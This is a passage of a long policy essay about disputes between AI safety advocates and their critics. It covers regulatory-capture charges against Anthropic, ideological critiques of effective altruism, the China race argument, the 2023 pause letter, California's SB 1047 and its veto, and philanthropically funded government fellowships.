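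Thresholds can also change. Andreessen predicted that AI rules would expand as social media moderation had, where he thinks a narrow power to remove terrible content led agencies and pressure groups to demand ever more censorship. The federal draft of October 2026 gives his prediction some support. If Sacks described it correctly, its computing threshold was a tenth of California's, even though leading models had become larger. But California's SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

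### Anthropic's answer to the capture charge

Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard and backed SB 53 only because Congress had not produced one. He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. He also thinks modest rules now would help AI avoid the kind of restrictive, reactive regulation that he believes hurt nuclear power.

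No other major AI company publicly supported SB 53, and OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". If the bill had protected the big laboratories well from competition, more of them would probably have wanted it. Anthropic may have gained a slight advantage, as a defender of Sacks could argue, because it already published much of what the law requires and the law therefore burdened its rivals more. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published safety frameworks by then, so the advantage can't have been large.

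Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer and frequent critic of Sacks, raised the different objection that a company that wants favours from the government does not usually pick fights with it. In mid-2025 the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had angered Trump's circle by lobbying against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, by hiring former Biden officials, and through Amodei's warnings about white-collar jobs. Mowshowitz (2025), in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*, could not see how this was good business. He wrote that a feud between Anthropic and the White House would help only OpenAI and China. He added that Anthropic had previously been so careful to avoid offence that many people who worried about human extinction thought it had sold out.

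This is decent evidence that Anthropic wasn't simply seeking favours, and its later refusal to change its Pentagon contract strengthens that evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Albergotti had suggested at the time that opposing the White House might eventually benefit the company, because AI researchers like to work for a company that looks principled and because presidents leave office. Anthropic could also seek help from state legislatures during its dispute with the federal government, and the dispute did not stop investors from buying its shares.

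Sacks has denied that he was targeting Anthropic. According to Nolan, Sacks pointed out that the White House had approved Claude for government use, and said the company had deliberately presented itself as a foe of the administration. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", which gives that claim some support. But deliberately antagonizing the federal government would be a poor way to capture federal regulation, so the claim weakens the charge that Anthropic was running a sophisticated campaign to do so.

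The charge of regulatory capture is weak when it rests on the direct costs of SB 53. It is stronger against a law with a low fixed threshold and against fifty different state laws. By the end of 2026, Sacks was making roughly this stronger version of the argument.

### Krishnan's grievances

Other critics care less about which company profits than about who ends up in charge. Nolan reports that in posts on X in October 2025, Krishnan, then still at the White House, described the EA and AI safety lobby as traditional allies of the left, now angry about their lost influence and credibility. He complained of an "AI safety industrial complex". In his view, safety groups were using their influence in California to "sneak in" rules that would in effect apply nationwide. He warned that overregulation would stifle innovation and could cede the field to China. He also thought safety advocates were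 out of touch, and *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that he urged them to talk to people who use, sell and adopt AI.

Leicht, who was trying to arrange a truce, called Krishnan's list of grievances "measured".

The complaint about California deserves the most attention. Most of the leading American laboratories are based there, and a company is unlikely to build a separate model for each state, so a California rule can affect people in Texas, who have no vote in California. This is a reasonable argument for a national law, but a weaker one for having no law. Mowshowitz complained that the ban on state laws came with no federal rules to replace them. "Sneak" is also the wrong word for a bill that an elected legislature passed and the governor signed.

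The charge that safety advocates are out of touch is only partly fair. People who use AI at work know things about its benefits that a researcher in Berkeley may not, but they have no special knowledge of how a much more capable model would behave. Besides, some of the people Krishnan's allies were attacking ran a company that sells AI to businesses.

Nobody outside the movement can check the claim that safety advocates are angry about losing influence. Safety advocates make similar claims about their critics' motives. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, told Zeff he thought Sacks was concerned that the safety movement was growing and that people wanted to hold AI companies accountable. Both claims could be true, but they don't help a legislator decide how to vote on a bill.

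### Loyalty, expertise and control

By 2026 several critics had shifted their criticism from AI safety advocates' lobbying to their moral philosophy. Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the military and intelligence agencies. In his Free Press essay *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), he called effective altruism the "unseen force" behind the debate on AI safety.

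Sankar first criticizes effective altruists for their impartiality. They compare competing needs on one scale, and he says they see no reason for one country, or even one species, to take precedence. They also ask why people should value their own children above countless later generations. Sankar then compares them to Vladimir Lenin, who believed that a small "vanguard" of revolutionaries understood the future and had the right to force everyone else to comply. He thinks effective altruists claim the same right over AI and want to restrict ordinary Americans' access to the century's most important technology.

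William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, had made the argument about loyalty two months earlier. In Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), he writes that parents care more about their daughter's smile than about a distant stranger's, and that human obligations grow out of such attachments. He says EA treats this preference as a defect of evolution.

Many philosophers who have never thought about AI would agree with Thibeau that complete impartiality is too much to ask of people, and so would some effective altruists. People who take the Giving What We Can pledge commit to giving a tenth of their income to strangers and can spend the rest on their family. It is also unclear what impartiality has to do with AI policy. An advanced AI that killed everyone would kill Americans and their children, so a voter who cares only about them has the same reason to prevent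 it.

Sankar's comparison with Lenin points to a real danger. People who are certain that they alone can prevent a catastrophe may decide that ordinary limits don't apply to them. But safety advocates who publish research or lobby a legislature are working within those limits, because voters and their representatives can still turn them down. Many Americans also evidently share their worry. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, though that answer doesn't mean they want effective altruists to govern AI.

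The fear of a vanguard is easier to understand in the case of AI companies. A few laboratories decide what the most capable models will do and who may use them, and some of their staff have had close ties to EA. Many of those employees are also becoming rich. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) estimates that share sales at the largest AI companies could release well over $100 billion for philanthropy.

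Critics who want the opposite policy share some of this distrust. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Sankar fears that effective altruists will keep AI from the public and Williams that they will let the companies build it, but both object to a small community having so much say.

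Thibeau turned the objection into a policy proposal in the version of his essay that appeared in *Compact*. He asks the government to buy AI only from companies that disclose the instructions and values they train into their models, certify that the systems will carry out lawful orders without "an engineer's veto", and allow government audits. He also wants procurement rules to favour open-weight models, so that a handful of laboratories cannot withhold a technology the country depends on.

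Emil Michael calls the ideology behind AI safety "dangerous", and his case is strongest in the setting Thibeau describes. Unlike a software supplier, elected officials answer to voters for how the military behaves, and a commander may reasonably want to know before a battle whether a model will refuse an order. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the Pentagon could use another supplier. People who aren't effective altruists can also object to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Thibeau's demand for disclosure is close to what many safety advocates want, though they might object to favouring open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

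### From safety rules to world government

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, took the fear of concentrated power furthest. In September and October 2025, he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the last tyrant of Christian prophecy. According to press accounts of leaked recordings, Thiel argued that the Antichrist would now come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety. He named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, as examples of the type.

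Thiel's argument doesn't depend on his theology. Suppose AI is so dangerous that nobody should be allowed to build it beyond a certain point. A ban in one country would fail because developers elsewhere would carry on, so an effective ban would have to be enforced worldwide. Thiel fears that an authority strong enough to enforce it would be a permanent tyranny, and that frightened people would welcome it.

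Andreessen had made a similar case in 2023. He wrote that AI is unlike plutonium because anyone can learn to build it from free courses and software. He argued that stopping it would take "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers", which would leave no free society to protect. Sacks wrote in 2025 that effective altruist billionaires were exaggerating job losses to promote "Global AI Governance", which he called a power grab. The *All-In* hosts claimed that before Trump's election the country had been heading toward a system in which only two or three companies could get the necessary computing power. Mowshowitz thinks this claim began with Andreessen and is at best a misunderstanding of something a Biden official said. He also noted that the hosts repeatedly agreed that AI poses an existential risk.

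Thiel and Andreessen are objecting to a real idea. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work shaped longtermism, considered whether some technologies might be so destructive that only global governance and very intrusive policing could contain them. MIRI's proposed halt would also need some form of international enforcement.

Andreessen's argument moves too quickly from limiting frontier training to controlling every computer. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are much easier to find than laptops. Governments have inspected nuclear facilities in other countries for decades without forming a world state. His point does get stronger with time, because as chips and methods improve, a dangerous model might need far less computing power, and enforcement would then have to reach much smaller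 machines. None of this applies to SB 53, which requires certain companies to publish documents and report accidents. Connecting it to world government requires believing that small rules reliably grow into large ones.

### The race with China

Andreessen called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk" of AI. He believes the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to export that system, so he wants American companies to build as fast as they can. Sacks has said China is the only other country with the talent and resources to beat the United States. The administration also has an economic reason to resist delay, as Forlini reports fears that any slowdown could sink a stock market that AI shares have lifted.

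The critics' best argument against a halt that binds only American companies is probably that, if China kept going, the United States would give up its lead and the world would still get the dangerous systems. The argument is much weaker against a disclosure law. A company that spends $140 million on a training run will not fall behind China because of another $1 million in paperwork, unless the paperwork also delays the release.

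Many of the people Sacks attacks want to beat China too. Mowshowitz says the dispute is about the means. Amodei has urged stricter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, on the theory that a rival without chips can't train the best models. Sacks defended large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Leicht, who supports liberal exports, argues that such exports lock China out by getting other countries to adopt American systems. Either approach could be right, depending on whether the best model or market share matters more. Export controls would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a critic can suspect the company's motives here as well, just as one could suspect any American chipmaker that asks for looser controls.

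Mowshowitz reports that one speaker on *All-In* put the chance that China wins at 30% and thought the chance of an existential catastrophe was lower. Even if both estimates are correct, which danger should guide policy depends on how much a given rule changes each probability and how bad each outcome would be. Suppose a rule raises the chance of a Chinese victory by one percentage point and lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a point. The rule is worth having if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as the victory. Two people who agree entirely about China will therefore probably disagree about the rule if one takes human extinction seriously and the other thinks it is a fantasy.

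The critics' case is hardest to answer when they combine the argument about competition with China with Thiel's warning about a world state. They argue that China wins if only America stops, and that making every country stop would require someone with the power to force them. The most likely solution is a treaty between the two governments that limits the largest training runs and lets each side inspect the other's data centres. This would fall well short of a world state, but no one has shown that the inspections would catch a government determined to cheat. Trump quickly rejected the idea of an international slowdown in September 2026, so negotiators have not had a chance to test whether they would.

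## Disputed policy proposals, from the pause letter to SB 1047

When executives asked for slower AI development in September 2026, they were repeating a request that no leading laboratory had accepted in 2023. That year, safety advocates proposed a pause, licences for large models and, in one notorious article, a worldwide ban that states would enforce with bombs. In 2024 they nearly got a law passed in California. Some people think the advocates brought the later hostility on themselves by asking for too much too early.

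### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer and asked governments to impose one if the companies would not. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors signed within days, by the institute's count.

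Critics objected that nobody could say what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, that the letter fed AI hype, and that other countries would use the time to catch up. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that the computing power used in training is a good proxy for a model's abilities, so a pause could apply to models trained with more than a set amount. The institute also said that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that biologists had halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s while they agreed on safety rules.

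The institute admitted that the rules it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause short enough to preserve the American lead was therefore too short to finish the rules, and a longer one would have revived the objection that other countries would catch up. The comparison with the biologists is also imperfect, because they were not racing each other for a huge market. It did not help that Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, founded his own AI company the same year.

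The pause letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. It would have left existing products and most AI research alone and affected only a handful of companies. Two months later, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei accepted the letter's premise, though not the pause, when they signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

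### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

A week after the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that six months was nowhere near enough and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries (*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, 2023). He wanted states to shut down the big computer clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every graphics processor sold.

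He also wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He argued that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He was describing what governments should do under a future international agreement, and he did not call for an immediate strike or private violence.

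The article divided effective altruists too. Defenders on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Yudkowsky was only being frank about what it would mean to treat AI like nuclear weapons. One pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another reader replied that Israel was a nuclear power attacking countries without nuclear weapons, whereas China has them. A third thought the plan made sense for someone almost certain of catastrophe, as Yudkowsky was, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%.

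That last comment explains much of the damage. Few readers shared Yudkowsky's certainty, so they saw a man who would risk nuclear war over a danger they considered unlikely. Andreessen's essay of June 2023 cited airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war as examples of what the AI risk camp wanted. Yudkowsky's article has the clearest link to later hostility of any proposal from this period. It is unfair to attribute its views to people who were asking for safety tests, but Yudkowsky was a founder of the field and hard to dismiss as a fringe crank.

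### Licences, thresholds and open weights

Most safety advocates spent the rest of 2023 pursuing more conventional regulation. In May, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain capability level. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July paper whose authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and discussed licences as one means of enforcement. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing, so the idea also had support on the populist right.

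Licensing reverses the burden of proof. Under ordinary liability law, a company may release a product and be sued if it causes harm, whereas a company that needs a licence must first convince an official that the product is safe. Supporters said governments already do this for medicines and aircraft. Technologists replied that regulators know how to test a drug, but nobody knew how to show that a general-purpose AI model was safe, so an official could refuse a licence for almost any reason. That was a serious objection in 2023, and it suggests that licensing was premature. Licensing looks less extreme now that the Trump administration has a system for frontier models that Lawfare considers licensing in practice.

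Computing thresholds were meant to exempt small developers from such rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union chose 10²⁵ for its law. A developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training it, but that amount is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

The proposals on open-weight models caused the most anger among programmers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a September 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. Critics answered that restrictions would stop outsiders from examining models and leave startups dependent on a few large companies. Some of these critics had invested in those startups. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration,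 a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them at that time. This advice supported the critics' position on the models of 2024. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so evidence of harm may come too late to be useful.

### Warnings that critics say proved false

The standard example of a false alarm is the language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Clark and Amodei both worked at OpenAI then, so critics can link Anthropic's warnings to an earlier one that was followed by little harm. But OpenAI had presented the nine-month delay as an experiment in responsible publication, not as a prediction of disaster.

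Biological weapons are a more important case. During 2023 some researchers warned that chatbots might soon help amateurs produce dangerous viruses. The RAND Corporation then had teams plan biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and in January 2024 it reported no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The senior Democrat on the House science committee wrote in a letter that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties (Lofgren, 2024). She was right about the evidence at the time, but many of the warnings were about future models, which RAND could not yet test.

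Developers have since trained models far beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe. That counts against anyone who expected the next generation of models to cause one, but the pause letter's signatories had not claimed this. Yudkowsky had written that everyone would die if development went ahead, but he gave no date, so three years without a catastrophe are hardly evidence against his prediction. Andreessen would reply that almost nothing could count as evidence against it. A commenter on the *Time* article predicted in 2023 that if nothing very bad happened for a few years, people would conclude that the "doomsayers were overreacting" and ignore the next alarm.

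### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047 was the first of these ideas to come close to becoming law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, after publishing an outline for comment the previous September. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security California Action. The last of these contributed a plan for a public computing cluster, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and gathered accounts from its backers.

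The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It concerned "critical harms". These were chiefly mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes an AI system committed with little human supervision.

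SB 1047 required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. It also required yearly outside audits from 2026, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for whistleblowers. It required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

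SB 1047 would have let the state attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. These penalties were much heavier than those in SB 53.

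Wiener and the legislature changed the bill a great deal on the way.

| Matter | Earlier version | Final version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance on benchmarks | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Adapting an existing covered model | No minimum cost before the adapter became responsible | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million |
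| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, under a nine-member board |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
| Civil penalties on developers | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Calvin explained the last round of changes as a response to industry, academic and open-source critics. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Anthropic had requested the limit on penalties and judged that this limit significantly weakened the bill.

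### Objections to the text

Several complaints were correct when the critics made them. Early drafts required a developer who wanted an exemption to judge whether a model was safe before training it, which the California Chamber of Commerce called a catch-22. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a legislative analysis strongly in favour of the bill, also found this requirement confusing, and the committee removed it in June.

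The same committee denied that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime". Yet the June amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The auditor would have been a private firm, so the certificate was not literally a government licence, but that difference might not have mattered to developers. The final bill kept the audits but dropped the certificate requirement.

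Open-weight developers had reason to worry about the shutdown rule. In the June text, the phrase "controlled by a developer" applied to copies and adaptations of a model but not clearly to the model itself. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, argued that companies would need a "kill switch" even for models they had given away. Wiener said he had never intended this, and the August amendments corrected the drafting error by adding the missing words.

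Responsibility for other people's changes to a model was harder to settle. The committee noted that customers could alter a model's behaviour by training it on about 200,000 more tokens (fragments of text), while leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, roughly 65 million times as many. But the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing needed for a model to be covered by the bill. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of changes. The later switch to "reasonable care" eased the problem, since a company then had only to act sensibly, not guarantee safety.

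Even a perfectly drafted version of SB 1047 would have discouraged some open releases. Brookings pointed out that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find it careless to publish a model with dangerous abilities. Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models altogether. Her prediction was too broad, because the bill covered only the largest models and extreme harms. Still, Wiener's side wanted companies to hesitate before publishing a model that could help someone build a weapon, while its opponents wanted such models to stay open until somebody had shown the danger.

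### The claim that founders could go to jail

Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, organised a letter in which more than 130 startup founders warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. The warning was based on a requirement that a senior officer certify, under penalty of perjury, what harms a model might cause and how likely the safety protocol was to fail.

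Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim "categorically false". Perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been perjury. Andreessen Horowitz conceded in its August letter that Wiener was "generally correct" about this. It objected more narrowly that officers would have to swear to guesses about uncertain risks, and that frightened lawyers would make them list every danger they could think of. Some people also feared that an ambitious prosecutor would abuse the provision.

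The bill would have let the state prosecute an executive who lied, but the founders' letter misrepresented this as prison for failing to predict the future. The narrower complaint was reasonable but minor, because prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges and juries convict even more rarely. The August amendments removed the criminal penalty.

Andreessen Horowitz also misread who would have to comply. It wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", but the bill defined developers as only those who trained such a model or adapted one with an enormous amount of computing. The firm listed three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations as evidence that the bill's coverage would spread, but that limit applied to adaptations of covered models. All three were trained from scratch, so the relevant limit was 10²⁶ operations, which no public model had reached.

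It was right that the largest models would soon reach the computing threshold. At the growth rate it cited, 4.1 times a year, training runs would grow tenfold in about twenty months. But models that cost less than $100 million to train would have stayed exempt, and only the legislature could change that minimum, except for inflation adjustments. The firm replied that even young AI companies often spend more than that on training. Some do, and it is debatable whether a company that can spend $100 million on a single model should get a small firm's exemption, but most people would not picture such a company when they hear "startup".

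### Who fought over the bill

The industry was divided over SB 1047. Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic cautiously supported it after the August amendments. Astral Codex Ten took the opposition of three of the biggest companies as proof that the bill was not a plot to protect them. Their opposition is good evidence against a plot by the big companies as a group, but weaker evidence against one by Anthropic, which had obtained changes it wanted.

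Researchers were also split over the bill. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most honoured scientists, endorsed it, while the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed it, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Li had founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which is relevant to her position, but Lofgren and a group of Caltech researchers had similar doubts about whether anyone could measure these risks. Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, so it is hard to describe the resistance as a project of the tech right.

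Trade associations had opposed SB 1047 from the start, but Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that startups and investors became much more vocal in the late spring of 2024. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* described a website launched by Andreessen Horowitz, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters and a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead". Supporters accused opponents of using loaded poll questions. When the two sides agreed on neutral wording, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

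*The Endgame of California's Anti-AI*, a hostile commentary in From the New World, said the amendments took the bill from "nuking silicon valley thrice" to nuking it twice, and that Wiener had delayed them until August to win favourable publicity. The complaint about timing had some merit, since founders had spent months reading drafts with real defects. But Wiener had been asking Y Combinator for suggestions since 2023, and in July he wrote that he was still waiting for detailed ones.

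### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it imposed strict standards on even the simplest uses of a large model, without considering whether the model was used in a risky setting.

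Newsom's objections differed from those of founders and investors, who had feared that the bill would reach small developers. He criticised it for leaving out small models. His preference for regulating uses is reasonable and works well for a model that screens job applicants, but it works badly for the harms in SB 1047. As Astral Codex Ten observed, a terrorist who adapts a model to build a weapon is unlikely to follow California's rules on risky uses.

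Supporters of the bill suspected that donors had swayed Newsom. Astral Codex Ten named Y Combinator's Garry Tan, Reid Hoffman, and the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and reportedly lobbied against the bill. Hoffman defended Anthropic against Sacks a year later, which complicates the view that these disputes were one continuous war. The suspicion is plausible because Newsom's stated reasons differed from the opponents' complaints, but no public evidence shows that a donor changed his mind.

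By the end, SB 1047 was a fairly moderate bill. It applied to no public model that existed when the Assembly committee examined it, the large laboratories had already promised to do much of the required testing, and big majorities in both chambers voted for it. But the drafts that developers could read in the spring of 2024 included criminal penalties, a new regulator and a demand to judge models that did not yet exist, which gave developers good reason to think that safety advocates were overreaching. The lobby against the bill was also strong, and its most alarming claim was false. If the sponsors had begun with the August text, their opponents would have had much less to object to, although Andreessen Horowitz's objection to regulating developers at all would have applied to any version.

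After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill and later worked on AI in Trump's White House, called the safety movement "a long-term friend" of people who want technological progress. He suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules or protection for whistleblowers. Wiener did roughly that with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, fifteen days before Sacks's October attack on Anthropic.

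## Political alliances, donors and scandals

Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 but still called the safety movement a friend. Other critics cared less about the text of any bill than about how safety advocates had gotten policymakers to listen. They said a few rich donors, one of whom was later convicted of fraud, had placed allies in the government and tied their cause to a Democratic president.

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

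In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, listed where they worked. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping then majority leader Chuck Schumer run the Senate's inquiry into AI regulation, each had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just published his licensing framework with Hawley, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees that write AI rules.

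The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical skills and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Most had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government in temporary placements like these.

In 2023, critics told Politico that the network funded by Open Philanthropy would draw Congress toward distant dangers and away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". Sacks later made nearly the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy's money was buying too much regulation.

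Little is publicly known about what the fellows did, and most of it concerns computer chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a fellow in his office when his staff and Elizabeth Warren's wrote letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill.

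An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied to Politico's report by pointing out that Horizon was a separate entity, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and lets host offices direct fellows' work. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and a few have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

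The reply about separate entities does not settle much, because a funder does not have to give fellows orders if the programme attracts people who already share its concerns. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave it another $11.8 million in 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows could work on rules in which their funders had a stake. The safety movement was not alone in buying access, since five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's account.

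The fellowships are poor evidence of an alliance with the left. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken some too. The fellowships are better evidence for the complaint that a small community with one main funder had unusual access to the people writing AI policy.

### Biden's executive order

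President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Much of the long order dealt with bias, privacy, workers and visas. The safety movement cared most about Section 4, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies training a model above a set computing threshold to tell the government about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The order did not create a licensing system or give any official the power to stop a release.

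The RAND Corporation, a think tank that does a lot of work for the military, helped write Biden's executive order on AI. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, has close ties to effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy helped fund it. Politico found that RAND had played a central part in drafting the order's reporting rules, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). A RAND spokesperson answered that the organisation exists to do research and share it. In a later letter to RAND, the Senate Commerce Committee complained that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, and that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. RAND had described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

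So people close to the movement did help write the part of the order that mattered most to them. Think tanks and investors do this all the time. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence, notes that Andreessen said he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago after the 2024 election to help with staffing and policy. It also cites a Bloomberg report that his firm influenced Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. RAND is also an odd target, because sceptics of AI risk could cite its experiment on biological attacks.

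Relying on an executive order was risky, though, because any later president could cancel it with a signature. Biden did not need Republican votes to issue it, so Republicans had little reason to defend it. In their July 2024 platform, they called the order "dangerous" and promised to repeal it. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting rules had lasted less than fifteen months, but AI safety advocates remained associated with Biden.

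### What Andreessen says he heard

In May 2024 Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, went to Washington to discuss AI with the Biden administration. According to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, they later said the officials they met included White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo.

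Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had advised him not to fund AI startups, because the government would allow only two or three large companies and control them. When Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!", according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the meetings were "absolutely horrifying" and that the young staff were "radicalized" and "out for blood", as reported in TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

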